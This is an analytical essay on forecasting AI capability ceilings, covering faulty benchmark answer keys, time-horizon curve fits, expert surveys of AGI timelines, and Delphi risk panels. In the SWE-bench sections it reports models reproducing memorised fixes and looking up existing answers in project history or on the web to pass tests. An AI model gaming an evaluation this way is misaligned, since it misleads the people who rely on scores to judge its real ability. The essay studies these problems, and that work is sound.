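*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to the best scores on five benchmarks up to the end of 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, an S-shaped curve fitted much better than a straight line and levelled off at 92%. But the curve had four adjustable parameters and was fitted to only eight data points. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

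His other fits show how unstable such ceilings are. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the best curve levelled off at an impossible 104%. On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, the best fit was a straight line, which has no ceiling.

The same problem arises with METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR fits an exponential curve to these horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth is fastest, fell in June 2025. Their curve had much smaller squared errors than METR's, but they measured errors in units of time, which gave the few longest horizons the most weight, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. They concede that the data alone can't rule out either curve.

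A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. This curve's inflection point was in mid-2025, so it implied a ceiling of about twice the best time horizon at that time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so the implied ceiling was probably no higher than about seven hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

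Ge and colleagues also offer a model that could accommodate this result. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the abilities of base models and one for the gains from training them to reason. A new technique can then restart growth after an old one levels off. If they are right, a ceiling fitted to past scores holds only until someone finds the next technique, and we can't predict from those scores when that will happen.

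### Auditing the answer key

An effective ceiling is easier to study because it depends on the benchmark, which people can inspect. The most closely inspected benchmark is probably SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from real bugs in twelve open-source Python projects. A system gets the code and a description of the bug, and it solves the problem if its fix passes hidden tests.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, because the description was unclear or the tests rejected correct fixes. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to problems that only one or two of the systems had solved raises the total to 10%. They estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is invalid, which puts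 its effective ceiling between 90% and 95%.

A larger audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found more faults. It covers 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. If nobody could pass those 82 problems and the benchmark's other 418 were sound, the effective ceiling would be 83.6%.

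Systems have scored well above that. Epoch AI counted the problems that any system had solved on any run and got 87%. An Anthropic model has since scored 93.9%, or about 470 problems. Even if it solved all 418 sound problems, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had thought almost impossible. Leaked solutions are one explanation. On one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the later version of the software that introduced this parameter. OpenAI also tested three models from different developers, and each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

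But leaks may not explain all of it. OpenAI's engineers counted problems as faulty if they were "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may still be solvable, and a system may sometimes guess the name or behaviour that a strict test requires. So 83.6% is a reasonable estimate of the ceiling for a solver that has never seen the answers and doesn't guess well, but a poor forecast of the highest score anyone will report.

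It also changes how to interpret a score. A system that scored 80.9%, the best result when OpenAI published its audit, had solved about 404 problems. It had missed about 3% of the sound problems if all 404 were sound, but about 11% if 31 of them were faulty problems that it passed from memory.

### Counting what any system has ever solved

An ever-solved rate is the share of problems that at least one system has solved at least once. It makes sense only where guessing rarely works. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who guessed at random 32 times on each question would get practically every question right at least once.

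FrontierMath suits the method because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which are hard to guess. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the best single run solved 29% of the problems in the three easier tiers. Over 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% at least once. The first doubling of runs added 5.4 points and the last added only 1.5, so further runs would probably have added little. Together, all the systems Epoch had tested had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%.

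Epoch guessed that repeating all those runs indefinitely would raise the total to at most 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of problems, which it considered cautious, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the systems of the time.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final count for June 2026 as 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

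If a third of the 290 problems were impossible to pass, the 165 that systems had solved as of 2025 were about 85% of the rest. Much of the models' apparent limit may therefore have come from errors in the answer key. This calculation is rough because systems may have passed some of the problems that contain errors.

Correcting the errors in FrontierMath's answer key raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts. The errors were therefore a small risk to forecasts of which company would lead, but a larger one to forecasts of when someone would reach 75%, because correcting them could bring that date forward without any change in the models.

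The share of a benchmark's problems that any AI system has solved so far is not a forecast of its ceiling. After tests of GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that AI systems had together solved nine problems in the hardest tier, or 19%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected tier, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. Epoch had corrected or removed 19 problems, but this explains only a small part of the increase. Even if all 19 had been impossible, the nine solved problems would have been only about 30% of the rest.

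### Faults that raise scores

In February 2026, OpenAI advised switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the advice in July. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 problems that an automated filter had flagged. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public problems), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

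Subtracting those figures from 100% would understate the effective ceiling, because some of the broken tests are too lenient. They let incomplete fixes pass, which can raise scores. Lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting only the problems with other main faults gives a ceiling of about 75% to 77%, though this is rough because many problems had more than one fault.

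The best score of 80.3% is still above that range, and copying may be the reason. In a test by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, 63% of one model's successful fixes came from looking up the existing answer in the project's history or on the web. Hyrax (2026) reports that the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked both routes. Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark after finding similar copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

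An earlier check could have found many of these faults. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random problems, done partly with Claude. The most common fault was lenient tests. The audit also found a problem where the test for an "is not one of" operator expected the wrong answer, so a correct program would fail.

An audit of only failed problems can't find lenient tests, and both audits of SWE-bench Verified selected problems that systems had trouble with. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) instead examined fixes that had passed the tests. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed these fixes and would have rejected many of them. A benchmark can therefore have an effective ceiling below 100% and still overstate how useful systems are.

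### When the measuring set-up is the limit

The time-horizon scale has no maximum, but METR's measurements are limited by its tasks. Few of these would take a person 16 hours or more, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, and the benchmark has hardly any longer ones. If the model's log-odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, its 50% horizon is about 20 hours. If they fall by 0.4, it is about 44 hours. The analyst can't find the right slope without longer tasks.

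The assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length may also be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement of how long people took and used an expert's estimate instead. The time horizons that a panel forecasts therefore depend partly on the choice of curve and on these estimates.

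A model's score also depends on the software around it. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in one with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. A forecast of 65% would have been close if the question had named the standard set-up, but far too low if it had named the other.

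Coding scores have similar gaps. Brand and Denain got 33% for one DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% using different software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the scores of retested models rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its own set-up in February 2026. A chart that mixed scores from the two versions would show the effect of the upgrade as a jump in capability.

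### Studies of saturation across benchmarks

For a broader view, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks. They compare the best score s₁ with the fifth-best score s₅ and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n],

where n is the number of problems. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top systems are too close to tell apart. It was at least 0.7, which they call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

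The formula uses √n instead of n so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the best score on 500 problems is 81% and the fifth-best is 78%. The index is 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. With n, as in the usual standard error, it would be 0.25, which counts as low. Switching between the two left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category, although the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

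Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since a larger n gives any gap more weight. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

More importantly for a panel on ceilings, the index doesn't measure how close the top scores are to the effective ceiling. Five systems that all score 20% would get an index of 1. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that a new kind of model can end it. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) measures the room left for improvement, but it assumes a ceiling of 100%. If a benchmark's effective ceiling were 84% and the top score had reached it, the benchmark would still appear to have 16 points left.

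### Wording a saturation question

"When will this benchmark saturate?" asks the panel about the models, the answer key and the test set-up all at once. An organiser who wants a forecast of capability could instead commission an audit and ask:

> What share of the version 2 problems that the audit finds sound will the best publicly released system solve by 31 December 2027? The system gets one attempt per problem in the auditor's standard set-up, without internet access, at a cost of at most $50 per problem.

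The organiser can ask in a second question what share of the problems the audit will find sound. People who know the answer key and people who follow the models can then disagree without distorting each other's forecasts. If the organiser also needs a date for saturation, she can ask when a system will first solve 97% of the sound problems, so that nobody has to answer "never" because of a faulty key.

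The auditors should check every problem, including those that systems already solve, to catch lenient tests. They should also define what counts as faulty before they start, because the estimates for SWE-bench Verified were so far apart. If they correct the benchmark before the question resolves, they should rerun older models on the new version to show the panel how much of any rise in scores came from the correction.

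Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had a question about the best FrontierMath score of 2025 that already included some of these safeguards. Its rules excluded runs in which software graded several answers and picked the best, and they capped computing costs at what a person would earn for the same work. Scores would also be adjusted or disqualified if leaked problems had substantially raised them, but someone would have to decide the size of any adjustment after the result was known. A safer rule is to count only problems that the organisers wrote after the system's training ended or have kept private.

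The organiser should also name who will run the test, and who will replace them if they stop. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page is now archived because the company stopped testing new models on the benchmark once it was saturated. OpenAI has also stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. A question about the last few points before a ceiling is especially likely to lose its source of scores, because almost nobody except forecasters is interested in those points.

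## Surveys about distant AI milestones

Forecasts of the year when machines will be able to do every kind of work have no answer key to audit and no score to extrapolate. Researchers have mostly handled such questions with large surveys in which each person answers once. The best known are by AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group also asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

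The table gives the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the earlier dates for occupations. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the fourth round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
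|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey and has moved 19 years earlier, to 2042, in eight years. But *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported a median estimate of an even chance between 2040 and 2050. The choice of respondents may affect the estimate about as much as the year of the survey.

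### What one round can show

A respondent to one of these surveys spends about 15 minutes on it, never hears what the others think, and won't find out for decades whether she was right. Delphi panellists, by contrast, see each other's reasons and can revise their answers, and tournament forecasters know they will be scored. The survey organisers don't give more weight to people who forecast well, because they have no record of who does. Averaging a thousand people's answers removes their random errors but leaves the errors they share.

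The survey is still a careful measure of opinion. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues. It kept the invitation vague about the topic and paid people to take part. It had also asked test respondents to think aloud while answering, to learn how they understood the questions. Each question went to a random sample of respondents, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

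The main worry about Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), raised by a reader, is that the 15% who responded might hold different views from those who didn't. AI Impacts could compare the two groups only on traits it could look up. People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier.

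In the 2024 round, the response rate fell to 10%. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. This may not affect the results much, since forecasts by industry staff on the LEAP panel differed little from those of other experts. The delay in publication is a bigger problem, because the answers were 21 months old when they came out and respondents hadn't seen any of the systems released in 2025 or 2026.

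AI Impacts itself says that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### From three numbers to a date

Each respondent in the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability, not a single date such as "2047". Half got the fixed-probabilities wording and estimated the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got the fixed-years wording and estimated the probability that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 years for occupations).

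The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three pairs, using the gamma distribution, which is skewed, starts at zero and has two adjustable numbers. For example, someone who gave the median answers about tasks would assign a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve can match these well, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. Finally, they averaged everyone's probabilities for each calendar year, as in a linear pool, and read off the year in which the average passed 50%.

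*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to test how much these choices matter. The table gives the years in which the pooled probability reaches each level.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task: gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation: gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
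| Both questions together: exact curves, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The choice of curve makes the least difference. Gamma distributions, like normal distributions, usually can't match three points exactly, and Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses. When he replaced them with curves that match all three points, the pooled result hardly changed.

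Replacing the mean with the median makes the pooled forecast look much more certain, because the median gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. He chose the median mainly because it gives the same answer whether one pools probabilities or years.

Other rules for combining answers fail on these data. A few huge answers make the mean number of years useless. For a 90% chance of machines doing every task, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was 457,000. Averaging the logarithms of the odds also fails, because a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the group's result.

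Combining the two questions also has a large effect and is harder to defend. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember one date whatever the authors do. Six of the seven articles he found that cited either date gave only the one for tasks. He is right about the selective quotation, but 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible sets of answers, and there is no particular reason to expect the truth to lie between them. His other suggestion is better: report two points on the curve, such as 20% and 80%, together with the range of opinion. The middle half of respondents gave the combined milestone anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048.

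### Where "never" goes

Some people think a milestone may never come, for instance because they believe there is a limit on what machines can do. The fixed-probabilities wording gives them no way to express this. Someone who thinks the milestone has a 70% chance of ever happening cannot name a year by which that chance reaches 90%. They can enter an enormous number instead, and the mean of 457,000 years suggests that a few people did.

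The curve then removes most of her doubt. Suppose she gives a 10% chance within 20 years, 50% within 50 years and 90% within 10,000 years. The analysts choose the gamma curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which for these answers passes through the first two points but not the third. It reaches 90% after about 100 years and 99.8% after 200. Adamczewski shows a real case in which a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, leaving 10% for a later date or never, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

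His exact curves fix this at the points the respondent gave. But they are still probability distributions over years, so they too must eventually reach 100% unless the analyst adds a separate probability for "never".

Pooling can then hide the doubters again. Suppose seven of ten people are sure the milestone will come between 2025 and 2065, with every year equally likely, and the other three are sure it never will.

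| Treatment of the three doubters | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2033 | 2045 | 2057 |
| Median of all ten | 2033 | 2045 | 2057 |
| Mean of all ten | 2036 | 2054 | Never |

The median gives exactly the same dates as leaving the doubters out, and would continue to do so until they made up half the group. The mean never rises above 70%, which fairly summarizes what the ten people believe. If the analyst instead gives the doubters curves that reach 100% over thousands of years, the mean does eventually reach 80%, but at a date determined by the shape of those curves rather than by anyone's opinion.

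The year 2843 in Adamczewski's table looks like such a date. He found that even for 2500, most respondents' curves made the automation of every occupation nearly certain, while a minority with low probabilities lowered the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities clustered near 0 and near 100%. A pooled 50% in 2110 therefore reflects a split between two groups, and few respondents hold that view themselves.

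Without asking respondents, it is hard to tell how many of the late answers come from people who believe in a permanent limit. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey that included that question. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only four of them (3.9%) thought AGI was impossible, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and the definition fairly easy to meet, so the percentages are weak evidence. They do suggest that belief in a limit on present methods is much more common than belief in a limit on machines in general, and a question only about dates can't distinguish the two.

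### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so differences between the groups' answers show how much the wording affects them. The table gives the median answers from 2023, as reported by Adamczewski, before any curve-fitting.

| Question | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Fixed years: chance within each period |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
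| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

On the tasks question, people given the fixed-years wording put the 10% and 50% points twice as far in the future as people given the fixed-probabilities wording. The pattern also appears for single jobs. With fixed years, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, while with fixed probabilities, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point at that date or earlier.

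One likely reason is that asking for the year when the probability reaches 90% implies that it eventually will, while asking for the probability in a given year lets people answer zero. If so, the fixed-years wording is better for studying ceilings, but it doesn't show what people expect after the last year it names.

The difference between tasks and occupations is much larger. Among respondents given the fixed-years wording, the median chance that machines could do every task within 20 years was 30%, compared with 2% for every occupation. The pooled date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. This order makes little sense because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, or very nearly.

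The questions also differ in other ways. Only the tasks question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question follows several about particular jobs, which may prompt people to think of the hardest job to automate, while "every task" stays abstract. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so wide. The gap is about three times the 19 years that the tasks date moved between 2016 and 2024. Adamczewski mentions that expert opinion on these questions may be unstable. That fits the numbers better than the idea that researchers hold a settled view that only one wording captures.

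### LEAP's question about AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen if it did. The definition requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

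The median expert gave an 80% chance that the milestone would be reached before 2100. Assuming it is, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Splitting the question lets doubters record their doubt, but it also means that 2050 isn't the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Someone who held exactly the median views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. This is only a rough guide to the panel's views, because the medians may come from different people. The 20% not assigned to any date also combines three beliefs: that AGI will come after 2100, that it will never come, and that it will come without a majority of the panel agreeing that it has. The last is plausible, since 22.3% of researchers in the Cybernews survey said that AGI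 already exists.

LEAP's date is also surprisingly late compared with the one from AI Impacts. High-level machine intelligence is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI in two respects, because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, and they answered 16 months earlier, when AI systems were much weaker. LEAP, however, sets a higher standard of skill and requires a majority to agree, which could account for some of the difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s, but these don't all use the same definition either. Comparing dates from different surveys to find a trend is therefore risky.

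LEAP has the advantage of surveying the same people repeatedly, so it can compare each person's answers over time. The institute did this for 264 experts and superforecasters who had estimated AI's overall importance twice, nine months apart. When the date in AI Impacts' surveys changes, some of the change may come from a different set of respondents, especially in 2023, when AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues instead of two.

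### A share of votes reported as a probability

An earlier LEAP question led to a dispute about what its answers meant. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would then say that each one best matched reality. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In November 2025 the institute published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

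A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that nobody had asked the respondents for a probability. The critic was right, and the probability of a majority can differ greatly from the expected share. Suppose one expert is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose it, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect a share of 23%, but the first gives a majority for "rapid" no chance and the second gives it a 23% chance. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability of a majority from zero to just under 46%.

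Another problem is that "best matched" requires panellists to pick the closest scenario even if none is close, so a vote for "rapid" wouldn't mean that the events in its description had happened.

The institute accepted the criticism and revised its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The original wording had already spread, however, and in December Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still wrote on his blog that experts saw only a 23% chance of that scenario.

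Asking about future votes is useful because the institute can poll its panel in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas nobody can directly measure whether progress has been "rapid". The question about AGI can also be scored this way, and it avoids the confusion by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

### Milestones due by 2028

Most of the dates in these surveys are too far off to check, but a few milestones are close. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 round, reports pooled forecasts of at least a 50% chance by 2028 for each of three milestones that an AI system would reach on its own: building a payment-processing website from scratch, creating a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one, and downloading and fine-tuning a large language model.

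The language-model milestone looks the most clearly met. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes AI systems that write most of the research code at leading companies, generate and filter training data, and supply the reward signal in the later stages of training. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems complete AI research tasks that would take an expert hours to days. Fine-tuning an existing model is easier than much of this work.

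The same evidence makes it very likely that AI systems can build the payment site, though a proper check would require a system to build one and a security specialist to test it with real transactions. The song needs a blind listening test with a named musician, which progress in coding cannot replace.

If all three milestones are met by 2028, that might be only weak evidence that the respondents were too cautious. If each forecast were exactly 50% and the outcomes were independent, the chance of meeting all three would be one in eight. But the outcomes are probably correlated, like those of the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, so the chance could be close to one in two. Meeting these milestones would also be weak evidence for or against the 2042 date, because people can judge fairly well what a coding system will do within five years and still have no idea when machines will be able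 to do everything.

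## Delphi panels on AI, with human and simulated experts

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer included machine intelligence in a Delphi study at RAND in 1964, and a Delphi study of AI followed in the 1970s. Panelists in both studies estimated when AI milestones would be reached. Recent panels on AI risk tend to answer conditional questions instead, such as how much a model that could solve a given test problem would raise the chance of some harm. Panelists don't have to predict when such a model will arrive, but there may never be an outcome to score their answers against, and the hardest problem in the test limits how capable a model they can consider.

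Some panels only rank risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 which of 24 risks are most severe and who should deal with them. The results therefore provide little information about capability ceilings.

### From a benchmark task to a probability

The pilot study in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* used five tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The organisers ordered the tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at one step of an attack if the group's model could solve that task but nothing harder. The organisers told them to assume a 25% chance of success without a model, a figure that came from professional forecasters.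 The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

Of the 20 people invited to join the panel, 11 accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. The organisers then dropped the answers of two who had misread the question, which left estimates from five people for the three hardest tasks.

The organisers split the experts into two separate groups, putting colleagues from the same organisation in different ones. The table gives each group's average after discussion.

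| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

On the hardest task, the final estimates of the three people in group A were between 70% and 75%, while both people in group B settled on 38%. An organiser who had run only one group would have seen close agreement and no sign of the other answer. Group A thought many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought real operations are messier than competition puzzles. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded her to think more about whether a task resembled a real network and less about how hard it was.

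Discussion didn't create the whole gap. The groups' first estimates for the second task already averaged 43% and 27%, when they had discussed only the easiest task. With so few people, some of the difference probably comes from who was in which group. Splitting the panel in two still worked here as an easy check on convergence.

### Fifty estimates a round

Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the method to whole attack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of model capability, for 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of the IDEA protocol's four numbers and a written reason, so each expert gave 400 numbers over two rounds. Superforecasters led the discussion between rounds.

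The task was demanding for the human experts. *Scalable Delphi*, which reanalyses their answers, reports that they left 13% of the rationale fields blank. One expert gave the same estimate at every capability level for one quantity, and another gave an estimate a third of the starting value, apparently having overlooked that value. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimates that a single scenario takes up to a month of part-time work. The human panel therefore covered only one of the nine scenarios.

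The same paper clarifies what "can solve" means, after experts in the pilot asked whether it meant once or reliably. The hypothetical model now solves the named task more than nine times in ten, solves all easier tasks, and usually fails at harder ones. The organisers also tested one of the experts who reviewed their starting values. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. They tested only one reviewer this way, but other organisers could easily copy the test.

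Experts disagreed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be because probabilities stop at 100%. Anyone comparing disagreement across the two kinds of question should first convert the probabilities to odds, since 90% is odds of 9 to 1 and 99% is odds of 99 to 1.

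The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. They treat a high correlation as a sign of sensible uncertainty, assuming that everyone has the same information. That assumption is doubtful when forecasting a ceiling, because an expert who knows something the others don't should be far from the average and give a narrow range.

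### A ceiling from the curve, and one from the benchmark

The analysts turned each expert's numbers into a curve. For open-ended quantities they used the PERT distribution, which has a lower bound a, an upper bound b, and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where m is the expert's best guess. They chose a and b to fit the expert's range. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 and her 90% range is 9 to 100. The fitted curve ends at about 165, which is another ceiling that nobody on the panel stated.

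They combined the experts' estimates better. Their simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that expert, which works like a linear pool and keeps an outlying expert's upper tail. It mostly ignores other connections between quantities, such as a higher success rate attracting more attackers. According to a comment in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong discussion of such models, modelling these connections would require experts to estimate even more numbers. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but doing so probably makes the upper tail of the total too thin.

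The benchmark also limits the risk estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* restricts analysts to benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. The top score on Cybench was 55% when the December team set its levels. By the end of 2025 it was 82%, according to the AI Digest survey. Once models can solve the hardest task the experts saw, the mapping gives the same risk for every stronger model.

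The wording also fails for the benchmark's last task. It describes a model that solves this task "but fails at anything harder", but the benchmark has no harder task. One expert may imagine a model that can only just solve the last task, and another a model that finds the whole benchmark trivial. The fastest team took five and a half hours on the hardest task in the pilot, and the organisers had left out four harder ones as less relevant.

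Comparing models with human experts avoids some of this. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Matching a top team is still a meaningful standard after a benchmark has saturated. But it doesn't cover a model that is far better than the team, so a panel interested in the upper tail needs at least one higher level, which the organisers would have to describe without a benchmark.

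### How a simulated panel works

In a simulated panel, language models play the experts. The organiser writes several personas, for example a threat analyst and a compliance officer, and gives each persona, the evidence and the question to a separate run of a model. Each run produces an estimate and a reason for it. Another run acts as mediator and summarises the answers between rounds.

The appeal of simulated experts is their low cost. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the December study's human exercise with GPT-5.1 in about 11 minutes for $11. They can also change one sentence in the question and rerun the whole exercise, which a human panel would not tolerate.

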